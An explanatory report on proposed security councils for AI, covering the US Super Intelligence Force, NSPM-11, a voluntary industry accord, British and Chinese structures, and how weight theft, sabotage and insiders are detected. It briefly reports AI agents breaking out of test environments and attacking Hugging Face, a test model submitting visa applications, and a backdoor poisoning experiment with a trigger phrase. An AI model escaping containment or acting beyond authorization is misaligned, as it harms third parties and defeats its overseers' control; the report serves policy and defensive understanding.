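# Security councils for AI governance: threat monitoring, security clearances and coordinated response

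## What a security council for AI would do

A security council for AI would be a standing body of senior officials from several agencies that coordinates a government's response to security threats involving advanced AI. In the fullest version of the idea, it would watch for threats to and from the most capable AI systems, decide who in government and AI companies may see secret information about those threats, and get the relevant agencies to act together when something goes wrong. As of early December 2026, no government appears to run a body of this name that does all three, so the idea is easiest to understand from the older institution it is named after.

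### The national security council as a model

A national security council brings together the head of government, the ministers for defence and foreign affairs, the intelligence chiefs and other officials relevant to the question at hand. Dozens of states have one. (The United Nations Security Council is a diplomatic forum of states, not a council of this kind.) The National Security Act of 1947 created the American council. Policymakers had come to think that diplomacy alone would not contain the Soviet Union, and they wanted the diplomats, the armed services and the new Central Intelligence Agency to follow one policy. The president chairs the council. The vice president and the secretaries of state, defence, treasury and energy sit on it by law, and the Director of National Intelligence advises it.

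Most of the US National Security Council's work happens in committees below the council itself. A question usually starts in a policy coordination committee, where officials of about assistant-secretary rank work out the options. It then goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and from there to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet under the national security adviser. The president decides, and each department carries out its share with its own legal powers and budget. The council usually commands nobody, and it has no police and no power to give orders to a company. Its influence comes from setting the agenda and preparing the decision, and lasts only as long as the president relies on the council. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the second Trump administration had ousted dozens of the council's experts, and quoted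 an official's view that the process the council led had "largely broken down".

This may help explain why the American council, the obvious body to handle AI security, has played so small a part in it. Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, published the guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* in June 2026. Horizon concluded from press reports that the council's cyber staff were not central to drafting that month's Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The order gives the council no role.

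Existing bodies are either coordinating groups or test institutes. The most important coordinating group is the US Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee at the end of November, which he will chair. The announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says the committee's purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. It also reports an investigation into a recent cyberattack and plans for faster incident reporting, but it gives the committee no role in either and no say over security clearances. Britain also has an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. The UK government's *AI to power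 change at the heart of government* lists the taskforce's aims as growth, prosperity and public sector reform. The taskforce's clearest tie to security is Jade Leung, whose appointment as Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute in September included advising the taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Two other bodies are less similar to a security council for AI. The Czech government has approved an AI council under its prime minister. UA.News' *Czech government approves creation of artificial intelligence council* reports that it will include business representatives and researchers as well as officials, with competitiveness as a main aim. In Washington, the council of federal chief information security officers has set up a working group on AI security, but MeriTalk's *New AI Security Governance Group Established*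 describes its focus as how agencies make decisions about, and with, their own AI systems.

Test institutes examine models and advise governments. The two most relevant here are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Neither decides who gets a security clearance or directs other agencies in an emergency. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate, monitor or respond to the most advanced threats. The federation was proposing a new centre, so it had reason to stress the gap, but CAISI's funding is indeed precarious. A second proposal, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, calls for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where intelligence agencies and AI companies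 would exchange classified information. That would cover threat monitoring and part of the work on security clearances.

### Why private companies are at the centre

The assets at stake belong mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most valuable are a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone who copies it and has enough hardware can run the model. The thief avoids the cost of training and can also retrain the copy to remove the refusals that the developer built in. A rival without access to the weights can use a slower method called a distillation attack, in which it sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

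States have reasons both to steal these assets and to guard them. A stolen model could help with hacking or weapons research, and a government that uses the same model in its own ministries also has to worry about sabotage. The US government already treats some models as strategic goods. Horizon noted that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, until then used mainly for chips and chip-making machines, to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

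Governments and AI companies each have some of the relevant knowledge, but neither has enough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that a few companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and the government is trying to catch up, while the private sector lacks expertise in national security. CNAS also expected the companies' voluntary commitments to share information to weaken as openness became more burdensome.

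For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for the security of AI. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and systems for sharing threat and incident information ranked second. The paper calls for cooperation because a few private labs face attackers with the resources of a state, which no company can handle alone. Its remedies include classified warnings to the labs, vetting of staff with access to sensitive capabilities, and joint plans for responding to incidents. These come close to the three jobs of a security council, although the paper presents them as separate projects. The ranking reflects the informed opinion of a small group. Several of the paper's authors also work for a company that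 sells security testing to AI labs. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and RAND, the research institute where some of the other authors work, asked its peer reviewers to check for it.

### Three kinds of threat

People who talk about "AI threats" may mean quite different events.

In the first kind, someone attacks an AI system by stealing its weights, corrupting the data it learns from, or breaking into the software around it. One possible target is AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, warned in a public comment (FDD 2026) that agents running federal operations would be a natural target for China, whose military doctrine favours crippling an adversary's decision-making before a conflict starts. The comment lists the BRICKSTORM malware, intrusions through suppliers,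 and malicious "skills" (add-ons that an agent loads to learn a task) as consistent with that doctrine. FDD is inferring from doctrine when it links these attacks to a plan aimed at AI.

The second kind is misuse, where the AI system works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm. Britain may have had a case in late 2026, when attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work.

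The third kind is an AI system taking actions that nobody authorized, which can happen without any ill-intentioned human. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms afterwards disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late.

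An "AI incident" is an event in which someone steals, attacks or misuses an AI system, or in which the system acts without authorization, with harm or a risk of harm. These kinds can overlap, since a model stolen in one attack may be used in the next, but distinguishing them is useful because their first signs tend to appear in different places. A spy agency may learn of a planned theft before the company does. Misuse often shows up first on the victim's network. When an AI agent acts without authorization, the best evidence is likely to be in the developer's logs, which no government agency routinely sees. An official who watches only one of these places will miss a lot, which is probably the strongest practical argument for a body that spans agencies.

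### Classified information

Governments classify information when its release could harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defines three levels by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Some material, often about intelligence sources and methods, is also held in compartments, which require approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is an official decision that a person may handle classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what a particular task requires.

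These rules fit AI badly. The weights of a commercial model are normally a trade secret but not classified, so the government's handling rules do not apply to them. But a warning that foreign hackers are inside the developer's network may well be classified Secret or higher, because it could reveal how an agency found out. The engineers who could act on the warning often have no clearance.

### The American agencies and NSPM-11

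Six US agencies and offices come up again and again in this subject. Horizon's guide sets out most of what follows.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified and military networks; under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber capabilities.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends most civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water; it lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026.
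- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads the investigation of computer intrusions.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees and coordinates the intelligence agencies, and now also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.
- CAISI, in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with frontier developers.
- The Treasury looks after the security of banks and markets, and since June 2026 has led work on a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would find and fix software flaws.

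President Trump's main instruction to the national security agencies on AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. Such a memorandum binds officials but does not regulate companies. NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. Most of it concerns how these agencies use AI themselves. They are to buy the best models quickly and from several suppliers, and to make sure that no company or adversary can switch off or secretly alter a system that soldiers depend on. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days.

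One paragraph gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' technology, including from distillation attacks. The partnerships may cover shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises and data centre security.

NSPM-11 replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Biden's memorandum was addressed to the secretaries of commerce and health, among others. Trump's is addressed to neither, which leaves out CAISI and the health department, the department that would matter most if the danger were biological. Civil-liberties groups objected on other grounds. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails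 on AI* (2026) dismissed the passages on constitutional rights as lip service. Those passages require agencies to respect civil liberties, but they make commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring compliance and name no outside reviewer.

Two of the memorandum's definitions bear on everything a security council might do. "AI security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment. This means that outsiders cannot read or copy the system, nobody can tamper with it, and it works when its users need it. The definition covers chips, servers and data as well as the model. "AI incident response" means preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage". Spillage is when classified data ends up on a system not approved for it. The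 definition expressly includes technical malfunctions as well as attacks, so a response team could start work without first proving that there was an attacker.

The definition is narrower than it looks, though, because it concerns harm to the AI system. It doesn't cover a criminal's misuse of a model that works properly, since the misuse neither degrades the system nor loses data. An agent that competently attacks someone else's servers fits only if that counts as a malfunction. The published text also never uses the term again after defining it, and no paragraph makes any agency responsible for AI incident response, though the classified annex may.

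Coordination also gets little attention. Three officials share the drafting of one document, the joint strategy on managing AI risks. Three more coordinate with them, and another four, including the national security adviser, review the result. When several agencies deal with the same company, they are instructed to coordinate "when practicable".

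## Who sits on such a council and what powers it has

The agencies are supposed to coordinate under NSPM-11, but nobody is in charge of making them do it. A council could do that, but how well would depend largely on its legal basis. The table sets out four designs, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Who appoints it | What it can compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | A minister or the head of government | Nothing | Whoever appointed it dismisses it |
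| Coordinating task force | The head of government, mostly from serving officials | Nothing itself, though each member can use the powers of their own agency | It lapses on a set date, or the head of government dissolves it |
| Body that can direct agencies | The head of government, sometimes under a statute | Action by government agencies, but not by companies | The head of government withdraws the authority, or the legislature does if a statute grants it |
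| Independent regulator set up by statute | The head of government, often with the legislature's consent, for fixed terms | Action by companies, through licences, inspections, orders and fines | The legislature repeals the law |

When a department refuses to cooperate, a task force has to take the dispute to the president, while a directing body can settle it.

CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, has a limited version of this power to give orders. By law it can order civilian federal agencies to fix a software flaw by a certain date, and Horizon lists such directives among CISA's main tasks under Executive Order 14409. It cannot give the same order to the military, the intelligence agencies or an AI company. A president can also instruct agencies directly. That executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the budget office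 30 days to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, and the government's personnel office 60 days to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Congress did not vote on either instruction, and a later president can revoke both.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a good example of the strongest design. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence, and it can order a reactor to shut down. Only Congress can abolish it. But the fixed terms protect the members less than they used to. In 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members and the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, another agency that Congress meant to be independent.

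### The Super Intelligence Force

The US Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating task force. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, just after hosting the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. He is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and became director only this summer. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according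 to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The White House does not appear to have published the Force's charter. Most of what is known about it comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays. According to the Journal, the Force will review the risks of AI and how the government now learns of hacks and breaches, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. The charter therefore seems to add no legal power. Officials told the Journal that the Force would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk. If necessary, the work can continue past its 120 days or pass to a government agency.

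The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles, who will therefore receive the findings of a group she belongs to. The two participants from outside the administration are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's previous AI czar.

A second summary of the press reports, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, says the final report to Trump must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It adds that the Force will examine whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of breaches. A general duty of that kind would probably need an act of Congress, so the Force could recommend a measure that its own members have no power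 to impose.

The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. According to the White House's account of the meeting, summarized in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the group exists for those 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the Force will lapse at about the time it reports, so it is not yet a standing body, as a security council would be.

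The members divided the work among three committees and a working group:

- Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, which is designing a system for AI developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems.
- Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that he would begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.
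- Ferguson leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility, which brings together the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead the working group on the accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September.

The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. Gold lists its three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses); and "model control and accountability", which presumably covers AI systems that act without authorization. Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA.

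These appointments may shape the conclusions. Curi found that Trump's cabinet is split over AI. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow the development of models or reduce competition. Sacks now leads the study of how large the risks are and co-chairs the council carrying it out, and Michael is designing the system for reporting those risks to the government. Horizon reported that the council's members in June included Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. None of this makes the study wrong, but readers should check whether it relies on evidence from people outside the industry. The Force has promised to consult some, including consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement agencies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

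The Force's dealings with companies show the limits of its power. In October, the week it first met, its four leaders warned AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not say what the penalty would be, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. By its meeting on 12 November the Force had changed its approach and was urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, in the hope that companies would report more. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays this in Arabic from a Bloomberg report that quoted an anonymous official. In both cases the Force depended on others to act, because it could not punish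 companies itself and could only ask agencies to limit their liability.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up.

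1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
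4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement to manage financial risk. It has an advantage over a promise to be careful, because a problem gets through only if several people with different interests miss it. But here the reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino describes no requirement that companies show them to the government. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

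The day after Trump announced the Force, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force has since acquired the working group under Clayton and Cairncross, which can press the companies for progress but has no known way to penalize them.

The administration and the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, where SpaceX, which now owns xAI, represented Elon Musk's AI business. According to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, it is to announce how it will set up controls that keep its models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its independent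 board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The order of these dates is awkward. An auditor who starts in December will have no agreed minimum standard to audit against until the end of January. If the board committees meet on time, they will review controls that are at most a few weeks old. So when the Force reports in February, it can say whether the companies set up the four layers but will have almost no evidence on whether they work.

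### An earlier American board and a proposed one

The United States has tried a weaker design. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, including how to respond to incidents. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent company, an airline and an oil company, as well as civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

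The board's main product was a framework for keeping AI safe in critical infrastructure, which the department published in November 2024. It set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The board ended two months later, when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. These included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The dismissals required no vote or hearing.

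The Force has more influence than that board did because its members run agencies and some of them see the president regularly, but it is no harder to abolish. It also has fewer independent participants. Mayorkas gave outsiders most of the board's seats, while the Force includes two outsiders and consults everyone else.

In *After Mythos*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino propose a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT). They wrote the memo after Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had cyber capabilities that the company judged too dangerous to release to the public. The council would be inactive until an AI incident crossed a defined threshold of severity. It would then quickly convene outside experts to assess the threat and the government's plans for responding. The experts would come from a National AI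 Reserve Corps, whose members would already be vetted and hold security clearances, so they would not have to wait months for permission to see the evidence.

Calling in experts when an incident crosses a set threshold would address a likely weakness of a committee of cabinet members. They can commit their departments, but few of them can judge whether a stolen file is a usable copy of a model or whether an AI agent is still active on a network. Rosen and Covino leave open who would set the thresholds and who would decide that an incident had crossed one. That decision could be difficult because nobody may know in the first hours how serious an incident is. A council that waited for certainty would start late, but experts who have other jobs would lose patience if it met at every alarm.

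NSPM-11 already requires part of the proposal. Horizon notes that it directs Kupor's personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. If that reserve is ready in time, REACT would mostly need someone with the authority to call it up.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Cabinet Committee has a stronger position inside government than the American Force. Under the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how British government works, the prime minister decides which cabinet committees exist and who sits on them, and a committee's decision has the same authority as a decision of the full cabinet. Ministers must carry it out or resign. This puts the committee close to the third design in the table, a body that can direct departments. However, security does not seem to be its main purpose, and the prime minister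 can abolish it at any time.

The committee has no power over companies, and neither does the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. To compel companies, the government has to rely on general laws. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before acquiring certain stakes in companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and ministers can block the deal. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further, letting ministers make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. These regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use this power against an AI system that was causing a disaster.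 Britain has no equivalent power for the slower work of getting developers to guard their model weights or report near misses.

China combines the council and the regulator. The Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, sets internet policy. Its office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, a state agency that regulates companies. The agency and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023). Under these rules, a company whose public AI service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can also demand an explanation of where the training data came from and how the system works. The party leadership makes the appointments and could reorganize the structure without public debate.

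The Chinese system has the compulsory powers that the American and British ones lack, but much of it serves to control what AI systems tell the public. The 2023 rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Such a model can still be stolen or escape its test environment. A government that copied this structure would gain strong powers without necessarily covering the incidents a security council is meant to handle.

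### What the US government can compel without a new law

The Force has no power to order a company to do anything, but some of its members and their colleagues do. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls on a frontier model. Horizon reported this within days but did not name the model or the legal provision, or say how long the restriction would last.

The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department can act unusually quickly under it, because the department does not have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, and the act largely exempts its decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. The department can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with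 Nvidia's most advanced chips in 2022. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Biden administration had already tried to apply these controls to models. In January 2025, in its last days, it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but a year later it apparently saw some use in such controls.

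Export controls address only part of the problem. They can stop a company from sending weights abroad, and they can also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, which matters for AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign. It is less clear how they apply to a foreign customer who sends questions to a model on an American server, since the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. They also don't help when a dangerous model stays in the country, as when an AI agent breaks into an American company's network.

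Other laws provide some of the remaining powers. The FTC can order companies to file reports on their business even when it suspects no violation, and in September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer AI chatbots. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and Shorouk News reports that within days of the accord it began preparing for cases against AI companies over product safety. In 2023, Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results, until Trump revoked it.

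Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, according to CNA. This may work for punishing a company after the event, but these powers do not amount to a general right to inspect a developer's security or to stop it from running an unsafe model inside its own buildings. Each power was written for another purpose and belongs to an official who may not want to use it.

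### Intelligence or civilian leadership

There is a reasonable case for Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the Force. Intelligence agencies hear early about planned thefts and have people who can assess a sophisticated attack. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's strongest groups of technical cyber experts. Rosen and Covino wanted the White House to have the DNI's office bring together all federal information on AI risk, because the office is the natural place to collect classified threat intelligence. The office also has experience coordinating many agencies, and Curi reported that Clayton was expected to bring similar cohesion to the Force.

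One argument for a civilian leader is that the council needs evidence from developers' own logs, which companies may be reluctant to give a spy agency, particularly when the logs contain customers' conversations. Americans have also long wanted to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic policing. The National Security Act of 1947, for instance, denies the Central Intelligence Agency police or subpoena powers. The NSA hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it can have reasons to keep a software flaw secret. A company that reports a flaw to a body led by intelligence officials therefore cannot be sure that the government will help to fix it.

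OpenAI and others in the industry argued in June that a civilian agency, not the NSA, should evaluate models. They have an interest in who does this work, since their own models would be evaluated, and CAISI, the civilian testing centre, has so far worked with them by agreement. Their argument seems to have had some success, or at least the work has not fully moved to the NSA. Curi reported in October that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews of new models, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

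The two positions mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Even Rosen and Covino, who favour an intelligence hub, think CAISI is better placed to gather reports from industry and results from outside evaluators. They would have the DNI's office combine these with secret intelligence and pass usable warnings to CISA and other defenders. That division of labour seems sensible whoever holds the chair. The Force does not quite follow it, because a Pentagon official is designing the system for receiving companies' reports. We can also infer less from the chair's background than one might expect, since Clayton spent his career in financial law and speaks of AI risk in those terms.

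An intelligence chief is least suited to leading on biological risk. The people who would detect and treat an outbreak work for the health department, hospitals and state governments, and most have no access to classified systems. The Force's risk study includes biosecurity, but none of its four leaders has a health role.

### Coordination or binding regulation

The Trump administration makes several partly independent arguments against regulation. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that then have unintended consequences. He thinks AI changes so fast that rigid legislation could be obsolete immediately. Trump's main argument is that rules would slow American companies down and let China get ahead. Clayton makes a version of this argument based on safety. He thinks a country that is behind faces more risks, particularly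 from its adversaries, and is less able to deal with them.

The administration also believes that self-policing is more effective than critics think. Kupor and other officials think that once outside auditors report to a company's board, securities law will do much of what a regulator would. Their reasoning seems to be that directors who have received a written warning can no longer claim ignorance, and that a company may be committing fraud if it tells investors its models are under control when its auditor disagrees. Officials also want companies to keep talking to them. Firms will admit less if every admission leads to a fine, which is why the Force recommended liability limits in November.

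Kupor's argument is persuasive against a law that fixes the details. Nobody in 2023 could have written detailed rules for the agents of 2026, and a rule that specified particular tests would probably have become outdated. But Congress can instead give an agency a general duty and the power to update its rules, as it did for nuclear reactors and aircraft. Clayton's favourite comparison supports this approach. He has praised how the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models in dialogue with banks and brokers, but that dialogue took place under binding regulation, and both agencies can punish a firm that stops cooperating.

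The securities argument also has a gap, because securities law protects investors and so works best when a safety failure costs shareholders money. An AI agent that damages a stranger's network might cost its developer very little. Lawsuits also come after the harm, often years later.

Critics of the Force want something more durable. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce concrete protections. The companies' record under voluntary arrangements supports their criticism. According to CNA, some of the breakouts by AI agents in 2026 became public only after independent researchers found them. Some industry leaders have asked Washington for regulation, as El Cronista noted, and in the accord they signed, they accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures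 into law.

Regulation also has drawbacks, which the critics discuss less. A new agency would take years to set up and would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. The largest developers can afford to comply with almost any rule, but smaller ones may not be able to, which might explain part of the industry's enthusiasm for regulation. A regulator also cannot replace a council, because if a foreign state stole a model's weights, someone would still need to get the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department to act together that night.

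On balance, the case for a narrow legal duty is stronger than the case for a general licensing system. Requiring developers to report serious incidents promptly to the government and allow independent security checks would slow research very little, and it would not write into law any technical standard that could become obsolete. The administration is already familiar with the idea. Kupor has suggested that the outcome may be regulation divided among existing agencies, and the Force's charter reportedly includes the question of mandatory notification. No such requirement had been announced by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, a few weeks before the Force reports, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

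## How threats to AI systems are detected

A security council for AI can act on a threat only after somebody notices it. That person is rarely a council member and is more likely to be an engineer who sees an unusual data transfer or an intelligence officer who learns of a foreign agency's plans. The evidence available to them depends on whether the threat is theft of model weights, sabotage, an insider or a distillation attack.

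### Theft of model weights

The size of a model's weight file makes theft easier to detect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief who copied it at one megabyte per second to avoid attention would need more than eleven days. The storage logs would record an account reading the whole file, and the network logs would record data leaving for an unfamiliar address. The developer is best placed to notice both. If it rents its computers, the cloud provider may also see the traffic, though often without knowing what is in it.

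Developers can make theft easier to catch by slowing it down. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, recommends limiting how fast anyone can copy data out of the systems that hold weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing that terabyte would take 100 days. But the limit works only on the route the developer is watching. Nevo's list of attack methods includes finding a second, less protected copy of the data and picking up the signals that computer hardware leaks as it runs. Picking up those signals might leave nothing in the logs.

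An intelligence agency would probably learn of a theft by monitoring the thief, either by intercepting the plan or by noticing that a foreign laboratory was running a model it could not have trained. The best-known leak of weights happened in public. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. A state that stole weights would keep quiet, and the victim might too, so published cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

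### Sabotage of models and data

A saboteur can change a finished model, the instructions it runs on or the data it learns from. Changes to a finished model are the easiest to find. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, and computes it again later. If anyone has altered even one weight, the two hashes will not match.

This check cannot detect damage done during training, because the developer then takes the fingerprint of a model that is already corrupt. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on such poisoning, in which they planted documents in the training data to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, both for a small model and for one more than 20 times larger. The models behaved normally without the phrase, so ordinary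 testing would probably have missed the problem. The experiment used a harmless effect and models much smaller than the leading ones, so it does not show whether the same number would be enough for a serious attack on a frontier model.

In May 2025, users of the social network X were the first to notice tampering with xAI's chatbot Grok. Within hours, they spotted that it had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization, bypassing the company's review process. That change was clumsy and its effect was visible, but a foreign state might prefer to plant a flaw and leave it unused until a war. Nevo points out that such a flaw would cost the developer nothing in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to spend heavily to look for it.

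The police usually handle physical attacks. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had written about AI causing human extinction. Many peaceful people have written similar things, though his writing may look like a warning sign in hindsight.

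### Insiders

Insiders misuse access that the company has given them, so much of what they do looks like ordinary work. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google engineer who copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google detected an upload in December 2023, about a year and a half after the uploads began. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

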